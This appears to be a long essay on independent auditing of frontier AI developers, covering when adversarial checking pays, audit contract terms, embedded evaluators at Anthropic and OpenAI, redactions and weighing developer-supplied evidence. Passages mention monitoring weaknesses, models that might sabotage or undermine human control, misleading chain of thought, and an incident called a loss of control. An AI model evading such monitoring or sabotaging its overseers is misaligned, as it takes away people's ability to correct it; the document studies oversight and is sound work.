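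Arms-control inspectors assume the other side might cheat, and try to design checks that don't depend on trust. For example, to verify the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of ground-launched missiles, experts developed equipment that could distinguish missile types by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) emphasizes that trained experts can independently validate such a physical measurement, but no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful outcomes before they happen.

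Some claims AI developers make are more like missile counts than predictions of harm. For example, whether a company did a training run above a certain size is a physical fact about its computers, and later hardware checks may be able to establish it. Brundage and colleagues had arms control in mind when they defined AAL-4, and they suggest it might eventually be used to verify cooperation between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards.

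For most claims, the financial auditor's attitude is a sensible default because it costs little and doesn't require anyone to take a view of the developer. Inspection designed to defeat cheating costs much more, so auditors need a way to judge when it is worth the expense.

### When deeper checking pays

Let p be the chance that the developer is concealing something material about the claim. Let L be the average loss if the concealment goes undetected, d1 the chance that the planned audit would detect it, and d2 the chance that a deeper audit would. The planned audit leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − d1) × L, and the deeper audit leaves p × (1 − d2) × L. The difference between them is what deeper checking saves on average, so it pays when

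p × (d2 − d1) × L > the extra cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planned audit would detect concealment 10 percent of the time and a deeper audit 60 percent, that undetected concealment would lead to a $200 million loss, and that the deeper audit costs an extra $0.5 million. If p is the probability that the developer is concealing something, the deeper audit reduces the expected loss by p × 0.5 × $200 million, or p × $100 million. That exceeds the extra cost once p is above 0.5 percent, or one chance in 200.

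The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table changes them one at a time, and then all together.

| Change to the invented numbers | Deeper checking pays once p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| The loss is $20 million | 5% |
| Detection rises only from 10% to 20% | 2.5% |
| The extra cost is $3 million | 3% |
| All three changes | 150%, so never |

Nobody has a good estimate of p for AI developers, but to use the formula, the auditor only has to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. Someone can believe that a developer is almost certainly honest and still hesitate to put the chance of concealment below one in 200, especially for a claim that decides whether a product ships. Anyone who wants to skip the deeper audit has to defend an estimate that low.

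The extra $0.5 million is roughly the gap between the estimated costs of AAL-1 and AAL-2, but auditors at AAL-2 assume there is no deliberate concealment, so moving up to that level can't be assumed to raise detection of it to 60 percent. Detection that good probably needs much of AAL-3, which makes the row with the $3 million cost more realistic. L should be the average loss, not the worst case. If a hidden flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing a $2 billion disaster, L is $200 million. L should also include only losses that detection could still prevent. If the model is already in public use, or if the auditor can't tell anyone what it found, catching the deception saves less.

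The formula leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects a deep audit may decide not to conceal anything, which would lower p. In the invented example, suppose the chance of concealment is 2 percent under the planned audit and 1 percent under the deeper one. The expected loss then drops from $3.6 million to $0.8 million, a saving of $2.8 million. The formula, which keeps p at 2 percent, gives a saving of only $2 million. An audit that deterred all concealment would never find any, so after ten clean years a company might conclude that it had wasted its money.

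The right depth of checking also depends on whose losses count. The developer may pay for the audit, but much of the harm from a false safety claim would fall on other people. If the developer would bear only $10 million of the $200 million loss, deeper checking is worth its cost to the developer only when p exceeds 10 percent, but it is worth its cost to society as a whole when p exceeds 0.5 percent. Between those figures, a rational company would decline deeper checking that the public ought to want. This is a strong argument against letting the developer choose the depth.

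Another problem is that d2 depends on the developer's choices as well as the auditor's methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a party hiding a violation has to get past only one check, and will choose the one least likely to catch it. An audit's chance of detecting a violation is therefore about as good as its weakest check. Suppose an audit would catch a swapped model or suppressed test results 90 percent of the time, but an undisclosed system only 10 percent of the time. Against a developer who knows this and can choose freely, its detection rate is close to 10 percent, and spending more on the two strong checks would hardly help. But the developer can't always choose freely. For example, an undisclosed system is no use to a company whose problem lies in the model it is about to sell. Unannounced checks also help, because a developer that doesn't know which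 check is weakest can't aim for it.

Deeper audits can also raise false alarms. Suppose the deeper audit wrongly flags an honest developer 5 percent of the time, and each false alarm costs $10 million in delay. That adds about $0.5 million to the audit's expected cost and roughly doubles the threshold, to 1 percent. But the extra checking will also find ordinary mistakes, a benefit the formula ignores. The calculation is still useful, but its answer is approximate.

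### The argument between cooperative and adversarial auditing

The risk that the developer refuses to be audited again is hard to put into the formula. Outside a few jurisdictions, developers choose whether to let auditors in. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document pledging, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that these steps are voluntary.

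The case against suspicion starts from the auditor's dependence on the company. An auditor that treats the company as a suspect may receive documents late, have lawyers sit in on every meeting, and lose the next year's audit to someone else. The public would then learn less than from a friendly audit. Honest mistakes are probably far more common than fraud, and cooperation is a good way to find them. METR discovered the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic let it attack the system. A company can also fix a problem before the report comes out, which Brundage and colleagues expect to be normal in AI audits.

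Staff candor is probably the most fragile part of the arrangement. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account and says it remains committed to outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who believe the story will be more careful about what they tell an auditor. Both sides of the argument could cite this case, because it shows how easily evaluators can lose a source of information and how much control the developer has over that source.

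Supporters of adversarial checks can reply that most of them needn't be hostile. A developer is unlikely to throw out an auditor for verifying a checkpoint if every auditor does so. A refusal would also be evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, citing financial auditing standards as precedent. The justification matters because developers refuse for different reasons. Charnock and colleagues describe companies' concerns about their intellectual property, which an auditor can often address by working on site under supervision. They also mention the worry that evaluators will uncover improprieties, which should make an auditor more interested in getting access. Legal duties like the one in Illinois may also weaken the threat of withdrawing access, but they're still rare.

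Critics of cooperative audits object that these audits make developers look more trustworthy than anyone has shown them to be. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. The audits gave investors apparent assurance until Enron collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluating companies on the companies' own terms will come to seem normal.

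Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a clean audit should reassure a reader. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader puts the chance of material concealment at 5 percent, and that an honest developer always passes. A clean report should lower that figure to about 4.5 percent if the audit detects concealment 10 percent of the time, and to about 2.1 percent if it detects it 60 percent of the time. If customers or legislators relax much more than the first audit justifies because an independent body was involved, the audit has left them worse informed about the developer's honesty than they were before, even if every sentence in the report is true.

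Defenders of cooperative work can answer that shallow audits are meant to find dangerous abilities and sloppy safeguards, not to test honesty, and that a clean result may be quite informative about those abilities and safeguards. Evaluators can also state the limits of their work, as METR did when it wrote that its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol was not robust formal oversight. Without cooperative audits, readers would often have had only the developer's own claims.

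These are good answers if the limits reach the people who rely on the conclusion, which doesn't happen automatically. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit, in which the auditor reports that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system can be relied on to help with new kinds of cyberattack. The sentence includes the duration and the access, but not the assumption that the company served the model it named and wasn't concealing anything. If a journalist or a minister quotes it, readers won't know that the assumption exists. Adding "assuming that the developer gave us the model it said it did" would take only a few words and answer much of the critics' complaint, and a developer who objected to the addition would be asking for more credit than the audit supports.

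The two positions are fairly close, since an auditor can work cooperatively and still run a few checks that would work even if the developer lied. They differ mainly on claims where the potential harm is large, the developer has a strong incentive to deceive, and only an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit would be enough, although neither is ready. The auditor can then help the developer narrow the claim to one that a feasible audit can support, or report that nobody can currently verify it against deliberate deception. Offering an AAL-2 audit as a substitute would be wrong, however good the auditor's relationship with the company.

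## Agreeing access, independence and the right to publish

Once an auditor has decided how deeply to examine a system, the developer still has to agree. In most places no law requires the developer to do so, so the contract largely determines what the audit can find and how much of it the public will learn. The auditor has the most bargaining power before signing, when the company wants to announce an outside audit but can't yet. After signing, an auditor who can't get a record can only complain or withdraw.

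### The terms to settle before work starts

| Term | What to settle | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and dates | Which claims, models and internal systems the audit covers, for how long, and who can change this | The developer points the audit at its safest product, or ends it while a bad lead is still open |
| Depth of access | Named checkpoints, records and tools; a way to ask for more; a public list of refusals | "Deep access" comes to mean whatever is convenient, and readers can't tell what the auditor never saw |
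| Choice of samples | The auditor draws logs and test results at random from a complete list | Every document is genuine but the selection misleads |
| Unannounced requests | A set number of requests that the developer must meet within hours | Staff have time to tidy or delete records, as Volkswagen's did |
| Staff interviews | The auditor picks the people, meets them alone and keeps the notes | The auditor hears only from people whom managers have chosen and briefed |
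| Redaction and publication | A closed list of grounds for cuts, a deadline for the developer's review, and the right to describe what is missing | The developer can bury a finding, or delay it until it no longer matters |
| Payment | Who pays, how much and when, whatever the auditor concludes | The auditor does better by pleasing the company |
| Other business | Disclosure of every other contract, limits on new ones, and a waiting period before either side hires the other's staff | An honest finding puts a larger contract at risk |
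| Protection for staff | A written promise that answering the auditor breaks no company rule | People who know of a problem keep quiet |

Audit contracts should be drafted with particular care about refusals of access, because no auditor can list in advance everything it will need. The non-profit research lab Transluce handled this well in its contract with OpenAI, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A developer with something to hide can still refuse, but readers will see the refusal and can draw the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

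Who chooses the interviewees can matter more than how many there are. Suppose 5 percent of a large company's staff know about a concealed problem. If the auditor interviews 15 people chosen at random, the chance of meeting at least one who knows is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54 percent. With 30 people it is about 79 percent. If the developer chooses the interviewees, it can reduce the chance to zero by leaving out everyone who knows.

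An evaluator with standing access to a company's internal systems has less need of unannounced requests, but it usually works on the company's equipment. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices and infrastructure, and a company can generally see what people open on its machines. A dishonest developer could see what the evaluators were investigating and get to the next record first. The sample threat model for a cyberattack claim assumed that the developer couldn't alter the auditor's own computers or notes, but this assumption fails if the notes are on a company laptop. The auditor should at least negotiate the right to keep, outside the company's systems, a dated list of what it examined.

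### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), an evaluator with this access can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, talk to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

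Without standards, companies and evaluators had to negotiate terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open. On October 15, Anthropic announced terms that give six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, with no right for Anthropic to veto their findings.

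METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Since some evaluators need permission to publish and others don't, anyone citing a result should find out which terms applied.

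OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for hidden misbehavior) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo announced. The table compares the arrangements that have the fullest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
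|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Much like that of internal risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected tests and transcripts |
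| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Pre-approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can request cuts of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Editorial control, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

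OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that no standards exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It has planned a follow-on assessment with Transluce for early 2027.

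The scope of METR's first assessment at OpenAI may matter more than the missing Slack access. The assessment covers misaligned behavior in one training run, the company's largest to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR sets its own priorities within that run. The run is a sensible choice, but a clean result would not be evidence about the others. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the sort of claim a developer would have most reason to misstate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the harshest case against the program, though the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. The article is right that a company that sets different terms for each assessor keeps a good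 deal of control over what they can collectively find.

Results from Transluce's six weeks can't arrive before 2027. But Anthropic has already let METR publish a long assessment under earlier, looser terms, which shows the effect a right to redact can have.

### What the developer can cut from the report

METR assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

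Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this and to state whether any finding depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

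The gap matters because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outside experts might well have weighed the missing evidence differently, but they have to accept METR's judgment.

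Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its right to suppress unwelcome conclusions. The report appeared while Amodei was calling for slower AI development and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. On the same day, METR also published a disagreement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would have treated a finding that threatened a release.

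The October terms for embedded evaluators are narrower. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, lists the permitted grounds for redaction as including customer data, attorney-client privileged material and model architecture details. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from the embedded program, so outsiders don't yet know whether the new categories would cover the sort of evidence Anthropic cut in November. The first report under the new terms should make that clearer.

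Apollo accepted an unusual restriction at OpenAI. It can't publish anything it learned in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumor and honest mistakes, but it also means that, without independent evidence, Apollo can't publish an employee's account of wrongdoing unless OpenAI confirms it. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is useful, but it works as a warning only if refusals are rare, because a suspicious refusal is hard to notice when a developer routinely declines for harmless reasons.

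Transluce's public report will exclude results about internal-only models, which leaves a different gap. A company may use its most capable model internally well before it releases anything comparable, and the public report won't cover that model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's complaints directly. This is a safeguard against managers with a release date to meet, but it does little if the threat model includes the board.

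Developers also want time to fix findings before publication, and OpenAI's principles for assessors include it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use. The contract should set a maximum delay, and the auditor should report the original flaw as well as the fix, or else published audits will leave out the problems that developers fixed before publication.

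### The security case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to keep some things from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. After METR's November report, McCandlish argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

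Giving evaluators access also creates more places from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) reported two security incidents at METR itself. In March attackers stole an API key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May someone systematically probed its public infrastructure and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An organization that works with several competing developers is an attractive target because one break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

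Evaluators and developers have worked out several partial answers. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restrictive, only the researchers directly involved know which developer and model they are testing, and they use codenames when they discuss them. Developers can keep weights and training records on site and let evaluators examine them there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The most useful answer is probably to separate what evaluators may see from what they may publish, so that they can base their conclusions on the whole record even if readers get only part of it.

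This separation requires readers to trust the evaluator, and Ajeya Cotra doubts that they should have to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Secrecy about the evidence therefore does more harm than in a financial audit, where outsiders know the rules for confirming a balance, because an evaluator judging the risk of losing control is often inventing the method. McCandlish's argument still holds, since a roadmap for faster development could be dangerous however badly outsiders need it. But Cotra's argument suggests that developers should have to justify each redaction.

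Security is a strong reason to keep weights and training methods inside the building and to screen evaluators. It is a weaker reason to restrict whom evaluators may talk to once they are inside and bound to secrecy. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An auditor who accepts such a clause should ask for written reasons for every rejection, because a developer could use the clause to keep out the investigator it finds most inconvenient.

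### Payment and other business

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, the consulting company, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In December 2025 they had already announced a multi-year partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large companies, with a dedicated business group and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

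On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

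Accenture appears to fail the condition on commercial business. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published in October, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a consulting giant that hardly depends on one client, so it could meet these criteria and still fail the letter's condition. The letter's condition seems better here, because the Accenture managers who sell Claude to clients would have a reason to dislike a damning evaluation. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, although it still let the companies pay for the audits.

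Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would remove the developer's power to reward a particular evaluator, but not its power to choose one, which Anthropic and OpenAI both still have.

Evaluators who refuse payment still rely on developers. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use that customers normally pay for), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluation. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. These benefits are probably small compared with a consulting contract, but for an organization that exists to study the newest models, losing access may well be worse than losing a fee.

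Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both claims can be true, since an investor in an AI company is neither the company nor one of its executives. An auditor in this position should name its donors and disclose its staff's personal connections to the developer, so that readers can judge its independence.

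Goodfire's work is harder to call independent at all. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve models, and thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work looks more like contract research than an audit, though it may still be valuable to OpenAI and even to the public.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

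On October 8, 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In the post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says the company didn't specify what he had done or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he adds. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which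 he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company insists that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns, that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for speaking up. It declined to give details, saying it keeps individual employment matters private.

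The public record can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, and the researchers are describing their own conduct. Both accounts might be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it.

Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he and his employer now disagree about what he was free to tell it. Whoever is right, a written list of what staff may discuss with the auditor, and a named person to settle unclear cases quickly, would have made it much harder for either side to claim afterwards that the rule was obvious. The contract should also require the developer to tell the auditor if it disciplines anyone who took part in the audit, and give the auditor the right to report this.

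The companies have since taken opposite approaches. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI has a list of approved contacts, which gives the people on it some protection but leaves everyone else more exposed. In the earlier example, the auditor who interviewed 15 randomly chosen employees had a 54 percent chance of meeting someone who knew about the hidden problem. If fear keeps half of those who know from speaking, the chance of hearing about it falls to about 32 percent.

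Whistleblower law doesn't fully protect employees who give information to outside evaluators. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. An employee who gave METR the same information would have to rely on the contract or on more general employment law.

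### What the law compels

The European Union has the strongest power to force access. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. If these don't settle whether a company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying incorrect or misleading information.

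Most voluntary audits carry no penalty for misleading information, so a developer that deceives the evaluator may risk only embarrassment unless the contract provides a penalty. The Commission can penalize misleading information, but a private auditor can't invoke the Commission's powers. Those powers also don't amount to a regular audit, because the Commission has to decide to use them.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires regular outside audits, while California's SB 813 leaves them optional. Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enroll with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Enrollment might keep out dishonest auditors, but it wouldn't give auditors access to developers' log files.

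Courts can sometimes obtain evidence that auditors can't. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. The process is slow and usually starts after the harm, but lying under oath is a crime.

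The embedded evaluator programs depend on the companies' promises. Both Anthropic and OpenAI connect their programs to the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September 2026. OpenAI could plausibly claim to meet the accord with assessments that fall far short of the employee-like access Altman pledged. Either company could probably let its evaluators' contracts lapse in 2027 without breaking the law, though it would be breaking its word.

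## Weighing evidence that the developer controls

Even an auditor with generous access terms gets most of its evidence from the developer, and it usually can't tell whether someone has doctored a log or memo just by reading it. But it can work out how hard each piece of evidence would have been to doctor, and give less weight to anything the developer could easily have falsified.

### Where each item came from

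For each piece of evidence, the auditor should record who made it, who held it before the auditor did, who selected it, and who could have changed it. These are often different people. Suppose a developer supplies 200 chat transcripts to show that its misuse filter works. Users and the model produced the conversations, an infrastructure team stored them, a policy manager picked these 200, and any engineer with write access to the database could have edited them. Even if all 200 are genuine, they may be weak evidence that the filter works, because the manager could have picked conversations in which it did.

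It's best to fill in this record when the item arrives, while the person who sent it still remembers how they chose it. If nobody at the company knows who made the selection, the auditor should write that down too. The auditor should ask the same questions about its own tools. If it uses the developer's model to summarize transcripts, for example, the summary is partly the developer's work.

### Ranking the evidence

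The table ranks evidence by how hard it would be for the developer to falsify, starting with the hardest.

| Rank | Evidence | What a deceptive developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results the auditor generated, such as its own tests | Interfere with the test, for example by serving a different model |
| 2 | Developer results that the auditor reproduced | Interfere with the rerun too, or report only results that reproduce well |
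| 3 | Records from outsiders, such as customers, hosting companies or other evaluators | Get the outsider to lie, or give it false information beforehand |
| 4 | Logs that the developer's systems made automatically | Edit or delete entries, or show only some of them |
| 5 | Documents that employees wrote | Write something false, or leave something out |
| 6 | Representations | Make a false statement |

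The order is only a starting point, because an item is only as trustworthy as the weakest step in producing it. An auditor that runs a model on its own computers controls nearly every step. If it sends questions through the developer's API instead, it controls the questions and the scoring, but the developer's servers produce the answers. In that case an outside record could be better evidence. An engineer's message from a year before anyone planned an audit also deserves more weight than a memo written for the auditor, because the engineer could not have been trying to mislead an auditor.

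Representations rank lowest because a dishonest developer would sign them almost as readily as an honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor puts the chance of concealment at 5 percent, and that 98 percent of honest developers and 90 percent of concealing ones would sign a certain statement. By Bayes' rule, a signature lowers the chance of concealment only to about 4.6 percent. If an outside record would always match an honest developer's account but would match a concealing developer's only 20 percent of the time, a match would lower the chance from 5 percent to about 1 percent.

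Ten signed statements from a developer are hardly better evidence than one, because a company willing to sign one false statement would probably sign the other nine. An auditor who treated them as independent would calculate a 2.2 percent chance of concealment, which is too low. The same problem applies to ten memos from the same team.

The ranking also doesn't account for which result the developer wants. A company that wants to look safe has little reason to invent an incident, so an embarrassing admission in a memo can outweigh a reassuring test. Highly ranked evidence can also be irrelevant to the question. Even if the auditor fully controls its tests of a released model, they can't reveal whether the company secretly trained another one, and the developer's logs may be the best evidence available for that.

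### Second sources and samples

For any evidence that could change the conclusion, the auditor should look for a second source that the developer doesn't control, such as a customer, another evaluator, a former employee, or the other party to an incident. If there is none, the next best option is to compare records that different teams in the company keep for different purposes, such as security logs and customer bills. A deceptive developer would have to falsify both consistently, which is harder and probably involves more people.

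When the evidence is a sample, the auditor should draw it. It can ask for a complete list of the records, keep a copy, choose entries using its own random numbers, and give the developer a few hours to produce them. It should then note any that the developer can't produce. It should also compare the length of the list with some other count, because a random sample from an incomplete list can miss the same things that the list does. (Tamper-evident logs, which a later section covers, make it harder to falsify the list.)

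Random samples are good for estimating how common something is but poor for finding rare events. If none of 300 randomly drawn records shows an incident, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all records show one. But if one record in 100,000 shows a serious incident, a sample of 300 has only about a 0.3 percent chance of including one. To find rare incidents, the auditor needs to write its own search and have it run over every record.

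### Refusals and gaps

The auditor should keep a dated list of everything it asked for and didn't get, with the developer's reason and the conclusion that the gap affects. The reason matters because the auditor's suspicions should depend on whether the record never existed, the developer deleted it, retrieving it would take months, or the developer declined to share it. In every case, the auditor still doesn't know what the record would have shown, so a good reason may clear the developer of suspicion but doesn't support the safety claim.

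METR has carried out three assessments that show how these rules work in practice, with quite different access and terms.

### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with this conclusion for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

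Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic had made, held and selected all of this. METR also had two sources that Anthropic controlled less. METR had run its own tests of the length of software tasks that Claude models could complete, though not for this review. Anthropic also allowed METR to speak to Apollo Research about what Apollo saw when testing an early version of Opus 4.

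METR relied on Anthropic's answers to an assurance checklist for assumptions it couldn't test. Anthropic had to state whether, for example, it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability, whether it knew of any reason that the chain of thought might look misleadingly innocent, and whether METR's access was good enough to bring out the best performance seen inside the company. METR asked for the answers to be visible to Anthropic's employees. This is an easy way to make the answers more credible, because colleagues who may know better can then notice a false one.

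METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic openly called for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. The design was good, but METR had completed only one interview by publication. METR found no substantial inconsistency, though a single interview is unlikely to reach someone who knows of a concealed problem.

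The most useful check was a follow-up question. Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought, meaning that it had hardly rewarded or penalized the model for what it wrote while reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer knows that each representation is true, since the person who signed it may never have checked. But this works only if the developer is willing to look for the error and admit it.

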